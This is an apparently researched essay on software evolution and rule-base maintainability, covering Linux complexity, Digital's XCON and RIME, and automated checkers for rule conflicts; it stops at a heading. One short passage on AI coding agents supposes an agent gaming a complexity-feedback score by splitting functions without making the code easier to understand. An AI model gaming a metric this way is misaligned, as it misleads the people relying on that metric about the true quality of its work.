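Godfrey and Tu explained much of this by the drivers, which made up more than 60% of the new code. Each driver lets the kernel use a particular kind of hardware. Drivers can be long and complicated, but they are largely independent of each other and of the rest of the system. Somebody writing a driver for a network card has little need to understand the one for a sound card. A working copy of the kernel included only 15% to 50% of the source files, and the parts that every copy needs made up a very small share of the code.

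Open source development alone doesn't explain the result. Godfrey and Tu mention that the maintainers of Perl, a programming language also developed by volunteers, had begun a massive redesign because its core had become almost unmaintainable. One core developer said newcomers needed "indoctrination in all the mysteries" before they could safely make significant changes.

Fast growth also doesn't prove that Linux stayed easy to change. In *The Linux Kernel as a Case Study in Software Evolution*, Israeli and Feitelson followed 810 versions up to August 2008. They point out that the number of contributors had risen greatly and that companies had assigned employees to the work. With more people working on it, the kernel could have kept growing even if each change became harder. They also found that growth became roughly linear after version 2.5.

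### How total and average complexity can diverge

Israeli and Feitelson measured complexity more directly, using McCabe's cyclomatic complexity. This is the number of points in a function (a named piece of code that other code can call) where the program chooses between paths, plus one. The kernel's total complexity rose as the code grew, but the average per function fell. The median function scored 4 in 1994 and 2 from 2003 onwards. The share of functions that scored above 10, a common warning level, fell from 15% to about 8%.

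The average complexity of a program's functions can fall without anyone simplifying the code. Suppose a program has 100 functions with an average complexity of 6, for a total of 600. Programmers then add 300 small functions with an average of 2. The total doubles to 1,200 and the average falls to 3, although the old functions are as complex as before. Israeli and Feitelson attribute the fall in Linux mainly to the addition of small functions, along with some real improvements. Meanwhile, the number of functions with a complexity of 50 or more rose from 15 in version 1.0 to about 400 in version 2.6.

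One of the improvements was to a function that translated requests to hardware. It had reached a score of around 600 because it listed dozens of cases one after another. Programmers moved the cases into a table where the function could look them up, and its score dropped to 6. The table is probably easier to maintain, but the program still has to handle the same cases, which the measure no longer counts. The measure also leaves out how functions affect each other, so splitting one long function into ten short ones lowers the average score even if a reader must now keep all ten in mind to follow what happens.

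### What forty years of evidence supports

Herraiz, Rodriguez and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of the Laws of Software Evolution*, reviewed research on all eight laws. Every study of open source software they list supports continuing change and continuing growth. Almost all of them provide evidence against increasing complexity, and the one clear exception is a qualitative review. Older evidence suggests that the setting matters. A 1988 thesis on Unix found that growth slowed in the commercial versions, as Lehman expected, but accelerated in the academic versions.

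Much of this evidence is indirect, because many of the studies measured size and treated accelerating growth as a sign that complexity was not holding developers back. Herraiz and colleagues go further and conclude that later changes are no more difficult, but this is hard to infer from size alone because the number of people working on Linux was also growing.

The law is also hard to refute because it allows for work that reduces complexity, and any fall in complexity might be the result of such work. Herraiz and colleagues count the Linux study as evidence against the law because average complexity fell. Israeli and Feitelson themselves read the same data as compatible with it, because they could see that programmers had worked to reduce complexity. A fair test would have to measure that work separately, which is difficult when programmers tidy old code while adding new features.

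### Code written with AI agents

AI coding agents, which write and edit software with little supervision, can put far more effort into each release than Turski's formula allows for. They can also change a program faster than its maintainers can learn it. *Beyond the 'Diff'* (2026) argues that this creates a new form of decay, "agentic entropy", in which agents rapidly change a project while seeing only part of it, and the effects build up from run to run. For example, agents are good at tidying ugly old code, but an odd delay or an apparently redundant check may handle a rare fault that nobody documented. Removing it would then make the program less reliable, even though the code would be easier to read. MYCIN's tetracycline rule carried the same risk because it didn't include its reason.

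*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) examines harnesses, the part of an agent's software that connects the language model to its tools and carries out its actions. Developers change harnesses at an extreme pace, and the results suggest that this has not consistently made the agents better. This is some evidence about the drawbacks of rapid change, but not about the quality of the code that agents write.

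Agents might also do the upkeep that people tend to neglect. According to *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026), giving agents feedback on complexity changes the code they write. The Linux figures are a reason for some caution about what such feedback rewards, because an agent could improve the score per function by splitting functions up without making the whole program easier to predict.

### What the laws predict for rule bases

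Most rule bases in practical use are E-type programs. Digital's engineers changed a large share of XCON's rules every year, and rules about public benefits have to change whenever the law does. Continuing change is therefore the prediction most likely to hold for rule bases. It is less clear that their complexity must also rise. The Linux evidence suggests this depends on how well people can keep the parts of a rule base separate.

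*Agentic Software* (2026) argues that the possible interactions between components multiply as a system grows while people's ability to reason about them stays the same, and that dividing a system into modules reduces the problem only by a constant factor. The claim about modules is too strong if the modules stay small and really are independent. If the 772 rules of McDermott's program had fallen into groups of eight that never affected each other, the number of pairs of rules that could interact would have dropped from nearly 300,000 to about 2,700, and doubling the number of rules would have doubled that figure instead of quadrupling it.

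Keeping such groups independent is harder with rules than with most ordinary code. A Linux driver works with the rest of the kernel mainly by calling functions by name, so a programmer can search for those names. Rules interact through shared working memory, and boundaries such as phases hold only if every later author respects them. The difference is one of degree, because functions in ordinary code can also alter shared data.

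A rule base grows by adding short statements, much as Linux grew by adding short functions, so a base of 10,000 rules can have the same average complexity per rule as a base of ten. Someone who samples the rules and finds each one readable would therefore miss how complex the whole base has become.

Belady and Lehman's measure, the share of existing parts that people must handle for each release, would be more informative. McDermott and Steele's 87 additions, for example, required edits to about 20 old rules, or roughly one edit for every four additions. Under the law of increasing complexity, that ratio should rise as a rule base ages, unless its maintainers work on its structure. Testing this requires data from a rule base that people maintained for many years, not a single figure from a young program.

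## XCON at Digital Equipment Corporation (1978–1990s)

McDermott's configuration program comes closer than most to providing such data. He began it as R1 at Carnegie Mellon University in December 1978, and Digital put it into regular use as XCON in January 1980. A year later he handed further work to a team at Digital, and by 1987 the rule base was about eight times the size he had first described.

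### The configuration task

Digital let its customers choose from a large number of options, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. An order was only a list of parts. Before technicians could assemble the computer, someone had to check that nothing was missing, then work out where each part went in the cabinets and which cables connected them. People called technical editors did this by hand. Digital had tried several times to automate the work with conventional programs and failed each time.

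McDermott started with a single model, the VAX-11/780. Digital supported about 420 components for it, and a configurer needed to know roughly eight properties of each, such as its voltage. A database held these facts, and the rules held the constraints on how components fitted together. Many constraints had exceptions. For instance, circuit boards plug into backplanes, which have four or nine slots, and a box has room for five four-slot backplanes. A nine-slot backplane can usually replace two four-slot ones, but not those in the second and third positions, because one regulator powers the first two positions, another powers the rest, and all the boards in a backplane must draw on the same regulator.

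The experts could easily describe the main subtasks and their order. Within a subtask, they described what they ordinarily did "unless" something was unusual. This suited rules well, because McDermott could write one rule for the ordinary case and a more specific rule for each exception. But the experts were poor at listing exceptions on request. They assured him that he had all the relevant knowledge, then looked at the program's output and asked how it could have done that.

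McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) describes how he turned these mistakes into rules. An expert would explain what was wrong with a configuration, and the conversation usually brought up related knowledge, so one mistake could lead to several new rules. The rule base grew from about 250 rules in April 1979, when it could configure simple orders, to about 750 in September, so special situations needed twice as many rules as the basic task. McDermott doubted that anyone could have built the program nearly as quickly with traditional tools, because its developers could find out what was missing only by watching it fail.

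### How XCON moved through an order

In 1980 the program had six main subtasks:

1. Check the order for mismatched or missing parts (196 rules).
2. Fill the cabinets that house the processor (87 rules).
3. Put boxes in the expansion cabinets, and modules in the boxes (256 rules).
4. Assign connector panels to the cabinets (30 rules).
5. Lay out the system on the floor (61 rules).
6. Choose the cables (36 rules).

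Another 106 rules produced the output. The main subtasks contained smaller ones, which worked like phases. When the conditions for starting a new subtask were met, a rule added a marker for it to working memory, and the program switched to the rules for that subtask.

Each subtask also had an exit rule that tested only the marker. This rule matched from the start, but conflict resolution preferred rules that matched the marker and other facts as well, so the exit rule fired only when the subtask had nothing left to do. The program then returned to the subtask it had come from.

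Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, reprints part of a trace. While filling the first processor cabinet, the program entered one subtask, assigning a power supply, four times, at steps 246, 269, 305 and 318. It did so after dealing with two kinds of adaptor, with the memory and with the processor. Anyone who changed a rule in that subtask therefore had to consider all four kinds of hardware.

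XCON rarely had to undo a decision, although human configurers often did. McDermott explained that the program made decisions in an order that let each one affect only the parts of the configuration that were still undecided. Packing modules into boxes was an exception, because the best electrical order might not fit in the available space. The program tried the best order first, then less strict ones, and added another box if nothing fitted. Elsewhere, the program depended on the order of its subtasks, so a maintainer who moved one could leave a later decision without the information it needed.

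### Growth from 1979 to 1988

McDermott's papers cover the first two years. *R1 And Beyond*, the edited text of a 1983 talk by Polit, a Digital employee, covers the middle period, as does KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an online history that repeats figures from a 1984 paper by McDermott and Judith Bachant of Digital. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives XCON's size after seven years. The estimate of savings comes from *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, an undated teaching page from Middlesex University.

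| Date | Rules | Computers covered | Other figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Simple VAX-11/780 orders | Three person-months of work | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | VAX-11/780 | 420 component descriptions | McDermott |
| April 1980 | 772 | VAX-11/780 | 9 unacceptable results in over 300 orders | McDermott |
| June 1980 | 500 | VAX-11/780 | After a rewrite | McDermott |
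| December 1980 | 850 | VAX-11/780 and 750 | Staff of 12; problem reports on about 40% of orders since May | McDermott |
| 1982 | 2,000 | VAX-11/730 and PDP-11/23+ added | – | KubeDojo |
| 1983 | 2,500 | All VAX-11 models made in the US, and some others | – | Polit |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | All systems sold in significant volume | 5,500 component descriptions | KubeDojo |
| 1986 | – | – | 80,000 orders processed; 95–98% accuracy; savings of $25 million a year | Middlesex University |
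| 1987 | 6,200 | – | About half the rules change each year | Soloway and colleagues |
| 1988 | Over 6,200 | – | About 20,000 parts in the database | Neumann |

Polit's rule count for 1983 is well below the count for November of that year, though the rule base was growing so fast that it could have gained several hundred rules between the two. McDermott dates the extension to the VAX-11/750 to October 1980, and KubeDojo dates it to March 1981, perhaps because one date is when the rules were written and the other is when they were released. Polit also recalls that Digital's team needed about a year and much help from Carnegie Mellon before it could maintain the rule base, which by then had about 1,000 rules.

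The early accuracy figures are harder to reconcile. In April 1980 about 97% of configurations were acceptable, yet for the rest of that year staff at the assembly plants reported problems with 40% of orders. McDermott sorted the causes into five groups of similar size:

- wrong component data
- wrong rules
- missing rules
- mistakes in entering the order
- reports where nothing was wrong

Judging by the first three groups, XCON's own knowledge was at fault in roughly a quarter of orders. By then, orders had become more complex, and all of Digital's assembly plants in the United States were using XCON. Many people at Digital were disturbed because, after the formal tests, they had expected XCON to soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly.

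The later accuracy and savings figures are second-hand, and the savings figure is better treated as a rough estimate.

### Three rules for one power supply

The subtask of assigning power supplies shows how much a reader needed to know beyond the text of a rule. McDermott printed four of its nine rules in English. Three of them, shortened here, deal with a module that is already in a cabinet with space for its power supply:

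- *Rule 2*: if the module is of any type and a power supply is available, then put the supply in the space.
- *Rule 6*: if the module is a unibus adaptor, a power supply is available and no H7101 regulator is available, then add an H7101 regulator to the order.
- *Rule 7*: if the module is a unibus adaptor and both a power supply and an H7101 regulator are available, then put both in the space.

A unibus adaptor connects the computer to wiring shared by many of its devices, and unlike other modules it needs this particular regulator. When a supply and the regulator are both available, rules 2 and 7 both match. As written, rule 2 would install the supply without the regulator, which is wrong for an adaptor. But conflict resolution puts rule 7 first, because it matches every fact that rule 2 matches, plus the regulator. Once rule 7 has filled the space, rule 2 no longer matches.

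Someone who reads only rule 2 can correctly say when it applies and what it does, but still be wrong about what XCON does with an adaptor. To understand "any type" correctly, the reader also needs to know rule 7 and that the interpreter gives priority to special cases.

Rule 6 evidently went before rule 2, which is harder to explain. Rule 6 requires that there be no regulator, but an absence adds no fact to a match, so on the English wording the two rules match exactly the same facts. The preference for the rule with extra facts therefore doesn't settle which goes first. If rule 2 had gone first, the adaptor would have got its supply without a regulator. Either the interpreter applied a further tie-breaker or McDermott's translations, which he called "rather free", left out something that mattered.

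A small edit could also change which of rules 2 and 7 fires first. Suppose a maintainer makes rule 2 also require that the order's voltage is known, as another rule in the same subtask already does. Rule 2 now matches a fact that rule 7 doesn't, so neither rule's facts include all of the other's. The preference for special cases no longer applies, and the bare supply might go in first even though nobody has edited rule 7.

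McDermott could reply that this is a manageable amount to learn, because a maintainer could read all nine rules together and he found that it often made no difference which of several matching rules went first. That reply depends on subtasks staying small. In 1980 XCON had 84 subtasks, not counting output, with about eight rules each. By 1987 it had 6,200 rules, which would mean about 74 rules per subtask if the number of subtasks had stayed the same, or about 775 subtasks to keep in order if each had kept to eight rules. Either way, a maintainer had far more to take into account than in 1980.

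### Why the rule base became harder to change

McDermott had an early warning that adding rules one at a time caused problems. In 1980 he and three colleagues rewrote the program in OPS5, a newer version of its rule language. They could have translated the old rules in a few weeks, but they spent four person-months reorganising them. This cut the total from 750 to 500, even though they also added some new abilities.

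About 100 of the discarded rules tested whether a subtask had reached its goal, which proved unnecessary. Another 50 fetched component data that OPS5 could handle more simply. The remaining 150 or so went when the team removed redundancy, replaced groups of rules with general ones and found simpler methods. McDermott was surprised by how much smaller the new version was. He concluded that incremental growth tends to produce a "convoluted" rule base that is harder for maintainers to understand. He expected that XCON would need at least one more rewrite.

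Soloway and colleagues report that by 1987 XCON performed satisfactorily but was becoming increasingly difficult to change. About half of its 6,200 rules changed each year, or about 60 a week. Wright (1993), in a paper on another configuration system, cites Digital's own estimate that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year. Wright calls the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the most serious drawback.

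The rate of change doesn't prove that the rules had become interdependent, because new products would have forced many edits even if every rule had been independent. A single yearly estimate from the late 1980s also can't show whether comparable changes needed more edits as XCON aged, as Lehman's law of increasing complexity would predict.

Neumann, drawing on an analysis of how intelligible XCON's rules were, reports that XCON's developers found it increasingly hard to make rules fire in the right order. Over the years they had used various tricks to force the order, so similar situations could look quite different in different parts of the program. Some rules also served more than one situation, so a developer who changed such a rule for one purpose couldn't be sure what else it had been for. Clancey had found a similar mixture of purposes in MYCIN's rules.

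Neumann traces the trouble to a poor match between the problem and the language. He writes that rules are "a way of defining a process without defining control", and that they work best where nobody needs to specify an overall order of steps. Configuration did have such an order, and the experts could describe it from the start. OPS5 had no separate place to write it down, so the developers had to spread it over the conditions of thousands of rules and rely on conflict resolution for the rest.

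Yen, Juang and MacGregor (1991), in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, describe XCON's maintenance as a "nightmare". They argue that the rules in large rule bases are difficult to understand and modify because nobody has properly specified what each rule is for. None of the three worked at Digital, so their description of XCON is weaker evidence than the account from the company's own staff.

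### RIME, a language with a place for control

Digital responded with RIME, a new rule language, and began using it to write a successor to XCON called XCON-in-RIME. According to Neumann, RIME gave developers three ways to make a rule base's structure explicit.

First, they grouped rules with a common purpose into problem spaces, each corresponding to a subtask. XCON's rules had also belonged to subtasks, but only because developers had added the right marker conditions to them.

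Second, they could give a problem space a problem-solving method, a reusable description of its steps. One such method suited many subtasks, and in simplified form it had four steps:

1. *Propose*: suggest possible actions for the current goal.
2. *Eliminate*: judge how suitable each one is, and discard the unsuitable ones.
3. *Apply*: carry out what remains.
4. *Evaluate*: check the goal, then either repeat the steps or leave the problem space.

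Once a developer had chosen a method, RIME supplied the rules that enforced this sequence, so developers no longer had to invent their own ways of making one rule wait for another.

Third, RIME had templates for the permitted types of rule. Developers couldn't invent a form of rule that combined several jobs, so maintainers could tell a rule's role from its type.

The power-supply rules show the difference this could make. The following version is an illustration, not Digital's code. In the first step, one rule proposes installing a supply alone, and another proposes installing a supply with an H7101 regulator. In the second step, a rule discards the supply alone if the module is a unibus adaptor. The third step installs what is left, and the fourth checks whether any module still lacks power. The exception for adaptors now has its own rule, whereas in XCON it followed from how many facts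 two other rules matched. Adding a voltage condition to the first proposal would no longer cause a supply to be installed without the regulator an adaptor needs.

This should make a rule easier to read, because its purpose is visible, and make the effects of a change within one problem space easier to predict. It helps less when the effects extend beyond that space. If a new rule uses up cabinet space that a later subtask needs, as Vent-slot did in the invented example, the four steps don't reveal the conflict unless somebody has written a rule that checks for it. Developers also have to learn the methods and decide which one fits.

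Yen and colleagues tried another way of making control explicit in CLASP, a research language. A CLASP rule names only the operation to perform, such as displaying the status of a car, and separate methods describe how to perform it in different situations. Each operation has its own policy for choosing among methods. For a car with low tyre pressure and low brake fluid, the developer would tell the system to run every applicable method, so that the driver sees both warnings. For another operation, the developer might allow only the most specific method. This policy is written beside the operation it governs, whereas in a language like OPS5 the reader has to remember a general conflict resolution strategy that applies to the whole rule base.

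Digital also hoped to learn more about its own program. Bachant (1988) writes in *RIME* that people understood XCON's task at one level, since the program performed well in extensive daily use. But their understanding "appears incomplete" when one considers building a tool to collect new configuration knowledge automatically. Designing such a tool would require knowing what kinds of knowledge the task involved and what each kind was for. Bachant presents RIME as a first step towards that, and as a help to the knowledge engineers in the meantime. RIME was an early example of the wider effort to model tasks separately from rules.

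### What the 1987 assessment could establish

Soloway and colleagues set out to evaluate the "potential for enhanced maintainability" of XCON-in-RIME compared with XCON. They could assess only its potential because Digital was still writing the new version, and nobody had yet maintained it through years of new products, staff changes and urgent repairs. XCON's difficulties had built up over seven years of such maintenance. Soloway's team could judge whether the new structure removed known sources of confusion, but not whether it would survive the same conditions.

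Bachant helped write the assessment and also helped develop the RIME approach, so she knew the system in detail but had an interest in the result. The comparison is also complicated because any rewrite benefits from hindsight. When McDermott's team rewrote the rule base in a new language in 1980, they made it a third smaller, but by his figures only about 50 of the 300 discarded rules were removed because of the new language. If developers found XCON-in-RIME clearer than XCON, part of the reason might be that it had recently been cleaned up. Separating the effect of RIME from that of the cleanup would require a second rewrite in OPS5, which no company would pay for.

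The most useful evidence would be records from the 1990s of how many rules Digital had to edit for each new product, how often an edit caused a fault elsewhere, and how long a new maintainer took to become competent. Neumann, writing a year after the assessment, called RIME only a "partial remedy". Digital continued to build on XCON, and its staff looked back on a decade of work on a core group of configuration systems in *Expert systems for configuration at Digital* (1989). According to Middlesex University's page, XCON needed expensive rewriting to restore its operation. These accounts show that Digital invested in making the rules maintainable, but not whether a maintainer in 1995 found the new rules easier to change.

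### Did it matter that nobody understood the whole?

In XCON's defense, it did a job at which several conventional programs had failed, and still did it well after its rules had become hard to follow. Few systems of its kind got that far. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, counted their own program among the "very few" rule-based expert systems that had entered operation. If XCON processed 80,000 orders and saved Digital millions of dollars a year, the company might reasonably have considered an overall understanding of the rules useful but not essential.

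Digital needed correct configurations, and it could check those one at a time. The former technical editor for the VAX-11/780 became XCON's "supervisor" and examined its diagrams before they went to the technicians. When staff in the plants thought something was wrong, they filled in a form, an engineer found the cause, and a maintainer corrected the rule or the data. The maintainers could correct a faulty order by tracing what had happened in it, without being able to predict how all 6,200 rules would behave on every order. A mistake they missed would usually cost some money and cause some delay.

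It is also unclear how much of the difficulty came from using rules. Siemens built SICONFEX for a similar task, configuring the operating systems of its process-control computers. It relied mainly on structured descriptions of objects and used rules in a minor role. Neumann puts its size at the equivalent of several thousand rules. A large body of changing product knowledge may be hard to maintain in any form, and XCON should be compared with another program that did the same job rather than with an ideal one that everybody understood.

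But the lack of understanding was expensive, as Digital's own staff reported. Polit thought that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. After struggling to take over XCON and a related system, Digital set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship to avoid the same trouble again. It then paid to develop a new language and to start rewriting a program whose output was already satisfactory. Digital had little reason to do this for the output alone, but it had to change about half the rules every year, and the maintainers needed to predict what their edits would do.

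## Detecting rule interactions by machine (1982 to now)

Digital's maintainers mostly had to work out for themselves how an edit would affect other rules. A program can do part of this work, because many harmful interactions are visible in the text of the rules. The first such checker was probably the 1982 program for ONCOCIN, a Stanford system that advised doctors on treating cancer patients in experimental trials. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe explain in *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* that even hundreds of test cases can rarely guarantee that a rule base is free of faults. Their program examined the rules directly, so it could check them before the rest of ONCOCIN was ready to run.

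### Six kinds of fault

The rules below are invented, for a university library.

| Fault | First rule | Second rule | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | If a reader is a teaching assistant, then lend for eight weeks | If a reader is enrolled on a course, then lend for four weeks | An enrolled teaching assistant gets two loan periods |
| Redundancy | If a reader owes a fine and ignored a warning, then block the account | If a reader ignored a warning and owes a fine, then block the account | The two rules are the same |
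| Subsumption | If a reader owes a fine, then block the account | If a reader owes a fine and is a student, then block the account | The first rule already covers every case of the second |
| Circular chain | If a reader is a member, then the reader has a card | If a reader has a card, then the reader is a member | Each conclusion depends on the other |
| Unreachable rule | If a reader is visiting, then issue a day pass | If a reader has a guest pass, then charge a deposit | Nothing ever issues a guest pass |
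| Missing case | If a reader is on the staff, then lend for eight weeks | If a reader is a student, then lend for four weeks | Visitors have no loan period |

ONCOCIN's checker looked for contradictions, redundancy, subsumption and missing cases. *Checking an Expert Systems Knowledge Base for Consistency and Completeness* (1985) describes CHECK, a program that also looked for circular chains and unreachable conditions.

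A checker needs facts about the subject as well as the rules. Finding the contradiction in the table requires the fact that a loan can't have two different lengths, and finding the missing case requires the fact that visitors may borrow books.

Suwa and colleagues considered contradiction the only interaction that was certain to be an error. A redundant rule may do no harm until someone edits one copy and forgets the other. If the system uses certainty factors, however, a redundant rule makes it count the same evidence twice. Subsumption can be deliberate in such a system, because an expert may want the narrower rule to add a little more weight.

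### How ONCOCIN's checker worked

The program first sorted the rules into sets that drew conclusions about the same quantity in the same context, such as the dose of one drug within one course of chemotherapy. For each set, it then found every condition the rules used, made a table of all the combinations of values, and looked up which rules applied to each combination.

One set of rules gave the dose of the drug Cytoxan in a treatment called CVP. The dose depended on whether the patient's blood counts called for a lower dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation, which makes eight combinations. Two combinations had no rule, and in another, rules 69 and 600 gave different doses. Rules 67 and 667 duplicated each other. Rules 76 and 80 also gave different doses in the same situation, but the program didn't report them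 because rule 76 was a default that ran only when the ordinary rules had failed.

The program treated every combination without a rule as a gap, so it could suggest rules for impossible patients, such as pregnant men. One meaningless suggestion was still useful because it led the team to realise that several yes-or-no values were really alternatives for a single value. The doctors and knowledge engineers also found the tables much easier to interpret than a list of rules, although Suwa and colleagues don't report a test of this.

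### What a checker found in finished systems

Preece and Shinghal, in *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification*, ran a later checker, COVER, on five rule bases that their developers had already tested and delivered. They called what it reported "anomalies", meaning symptoms of probable errors. Preece, in *Building the Right System Right*, gives counts for four of the systems:

| System | Task | Size in rules or similar objects | Redundancy | Contradiction | Circular chains | Missing cases |
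|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU FDIR (NASA) | Fault diagnosis | 170 | 10 | – | – | – |
| TAPES | Recommending adhesive tapes | 230 | 5 | 4 | – | 16 |
| DISPLAN (UK health service) | Planning patients' care | 405 | 5 | 40 | 4 | 17 |
| DMS1 (Bell Canada) | Fault diagnosis | 1,060 | 7 | 10 | – | – |

Here redundancy includes subsumption and rules that can never fire. Preece labels the figures as anomalies, but at least some seem to be confirmed errors. Menzies (1999) writes in *Knowledge maintenance* that COVER reported 59 missing rules in DISPLAN, of which 17 were true errors. For DISPLAN's circular chains, Menzies lists 20 errors among 24 reports, but Preece lists 4. Preece's figure seems more likely, because Preece and Shinghal mention that designers had intended some of the loops. The 20 that Menzies counts as errors may be the harmless ones.

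Some of the errors were simple. A NASA rule never fired because it required one device to be off and another to be on, a combination that could not occur. The first condition should have been "on". A contradiction in DISPLAN was harder to see. For a homeless patient, one rule set "going home" to "no" and another set every home assessment category to "irrelevant". Each rule looks sensible until the reader checks the list of categories, which includes "going home".

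In DMS1, one rule had four conditions, and another had only the first three and gave slightly different repair advice. The system worked because the longer rule came first in the file and the interpreter tried rules in that order. Preece and Shinghal pointed out that this made the system harder to understand and maintain, though they didn't count it as an error. Adding "and the fourth condition is false" to the shorter rule would have made the order irrelevant, but nobody did so, because the rules would have become more complex.

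These results show that checkers find real faults, but not how many they miss. Other researchers estimated that by planting faults. In a 41-rule system at the University of Minnesota, a basic checker found 19% to 38% of them, depending on when in development the fault entered. Testing the system against its intended functions found 62% to 92%, though the system was small enough to test exhaustively. At the University of Savoie, researchers planted faults in three versions of a 207-rule system. Two checkers and a program that generated test cases together found at least 61% in each version, and fewer than 29% of the detected faults were found by more than one tool.

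In an experiment on two systems from the nuclear power industry, groups with a checking tool found almost twice as many planted faults as groups without one, in 18% less time and with half as many false alarms. Groups using an enhanced version of COVER still found only 59% of the planted faults, so a rule base that passes such a check may contain many faults.

### Nineteen million pairs

XCON's 6,200 rules form 19,216,900 pairs (6,200 × 6,199 / 2). A person who spent one minute on each pair would need more than 36 years without a break. The rules also form about 39.7 billion groups of three.

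A computer can easily compare 19 million pairs of rules, and it can skip most of them. To find contradictions, it needs to compare only rules that draw conclusions about the same thing. COVER saved time similarly by fully comparing two rules' conditions only if their conclusions were equivalent or contradictory.

Chains are harder, because a fault may involve several rules and appear in no pair of them. DISPLAN contained these three:

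- If the patient's mental state is lucid, then there is no problem with mental state.
- If the patient's mental state is lucid, then the assessment of mental state is irrelevant.
- If the assessment of any category is irrelevant, then there is no problem with that category.

The first rule is redundant, because the other two together reach the same conclusion. The developers had introduced the idea of an irrelevant assessment without fully updating the older rules. To find such a redundancy, a checker has to follow chains of rules from the possible inputs to the conclusions. Preece and Shinghal estimate the number of paths as bᵈ, where b is the average number of conditions in a rule and d is the average number of rules in a chain. With three conditions per rule, chains of four rules give 81 paths and chains of ten give 59,049.

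Preece reports in *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems* that the checker KB-Reducer needed ten hours of computing time for 570 rules. It worked out which sets of inputs led to each conclusion, generating 35,000 sets. Because each input can be true, false or unmentioned, n inputs can produce up to 3ⁿ sets, or about 847 billion for 25 inputs. None of the systems in these studies came close to that limit, mainly because their chains of rules were short.

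Most of these checkers also treat rules as statements that are true or false and largely ignore what happens as rules change working memory. KB-Reducer, for example, assumes there is no conflict resolution. Preece considers this approach too approximate to work well on programs in languages like OPS5, which XCON used.

Suppose a checker for the invented cabinet rules includes the constraint that a slot can hold only one thing. It could report that Vent-slot conflicts with Place-supply, the fault that made the customer buy a second cabinet. But it would also report that Cover-slot conflicts with both rules. The maintainer would have to work out which of the three conflicts the interpreter resolves correctly, and that depends on the order in which the rules fire.

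### Will the rules stop, and does their order matter?

Researchers on active databases studied order directly. An active database contains production rules that run automatically when someone changes the data, and a rule's own changes can trigger further rules. Aiken, Widom and Hellerstein, who later called rule processing "unstructured, unpredictable, and often nondeterministic" in a passage that *Handling Termination in a Logical Language for Active Rules* quotes, defined three properties in *Behavior of Database Production Rules* (1992):

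- *Termination*: the rules always stop, whatever the starting data.
- *Confluence*: the final data are the same whatever order the interpreter chooses among rules that are ready to run.
- *Observable determinism*: the outputs that a user can see, and their order, are also the same whatever order the interpreter chooses.

A system can have the second property without the third. If two rules each send a customer a message, the messages may arrive in either order even though the final state of the database is the same.

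To test for termination, the analyst draws a triggering graph. Each rule is a point, and an arrow runs from one rule to another if the first rule's action could trigger the second. If the arrows form no loops, the rules must eventually stop, because every chain of triggering runs out of rules.

Consider three rules for a shop's stock database:

- *Reorder*: when an item's stock changes, if it is below 20, then add an order for 10.
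- *Receive*: when a new order appears, then add its quantity to the stock.
- *Log*: when a new order appears, then write a line in the purchase log.

Reorder has arrows to Receive and Log, because it adds orders. Receive has an arrow to Reorder, because it changes the stock. Log triggers nothing. The graph therefore has a loop from Reorder to Receive and back, so the test can't confirm that the rules stop.

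They do stop, however. If a sale leaves 3 items, the first order raises the stock to 13 and the second raises it to 23, and Reorder's condition then fails. The test is conservative, meaning that it never wrongly confirms termination but fails to confirm it for many rule sets that do terminate. It flags this loop because it considers which data a rule changes but ignores the new values. If a programmer had mistakenly written Receive to subtract the quantity, the arrows would be the same, but the stock would go from 3 to −7 to −17 and so on forever.

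Later methods analyze the rules in more detail. The method in *Active rule termination analysis* removes an arrow if it can prove that the first rule never triggers the second with the second rule's condition satisfied. For instance, if Receive always set the stock to 50, the method would remove the arrow back to Reorder, since 50 is not below 20. *Constraint-Based Termination Analysis for Cyclic Active Database Rules*, by Debray and Hickey, handles many loops that, like this one, repeat until the data meet some condition.

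The test for confluence checks whether two rules commute, meaning they produce the same result in either order. Receive and Log commute because they change different data and neither reads what the other writes. The rules in W3C's shop example may not, because the discount changes the cart's value and the promotion reads it. The analysis also has to include any rules that either of the two can trigger, since a triggered rule may run before the other rule in the pair. If all the relevant pairs commute and the rules terminate, the final data don't depend on the order. This test is also conservative. It will report two rules that add 5 and 10 to the same number, even though they commute, if it only checks whether both change that number.

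Better methods can reduce false alarms but can't eliminate them for every rule set. Rules that can keep adding facts can imitate any computer program, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. Whether such rules will stop (termination) is therefore undecidable. Whether their order affects the result (confluence) is also undecidable, because someone could add two conflicting rules that become active only if the imitated program finishes, and deciding whether order matters would then require deciding whether the program finishes. If a rule base can use only a fixed, finite set of facts, a checker could in principle examine every state, but 40 yes-or-no facts have about a trillion possible states.

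### Decision tables, solvers and language models

Many businesses now write rules directly as decision tables, with a row for each rule and a column for each input. Decision Model and Notation, a standard from 2015, lets the author declare that at most one row may match any case. A checker can then look for overlaps, where two rows match the same case, and gaps, where no row does. This resembles the ONCOCIN method, except that people write the table instead of having the program construct it. Checking works well within one table, but a fault can still arise when the output of one table becomes the input of another.

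Logic solvers can handle rules that don't fit neatly into a table. To check two rules for a contradiction, the program asks the solver for a case x that satisfies

conditions₁(x) ∧ conditions₂(x) ∧ result₁(x) ≠ result₂(x)

The symbol ∧ means "and". For the library rules, the solver would return an enrolled teaching assistant. If the two rules never contradict each other, the solver can prove it without trying the cases one by one. Amazon Web Services uses solvers to check whether a customer's access rules would let the public read private data. Solvers usually finish quickly, but some questions take too long and others are undecidable.

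Language models can help with the parts of checking that used to need a person. They can suggest facts that a checker lacks, such as that a book has one loan period, or judge which reported anomalies are likely to be real. They can also translate written policies into logic. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, released in 2025, use a language model to do this, and a solver then tests a chatbot's answers against the resulting rules. The solver's result applies to the translated rules, so if the model mistranslated the policy, even a correct proof will be about the wrong rules. Someone who can read both the policy and the logic still has to compare them.

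### What a proof lets a person predict

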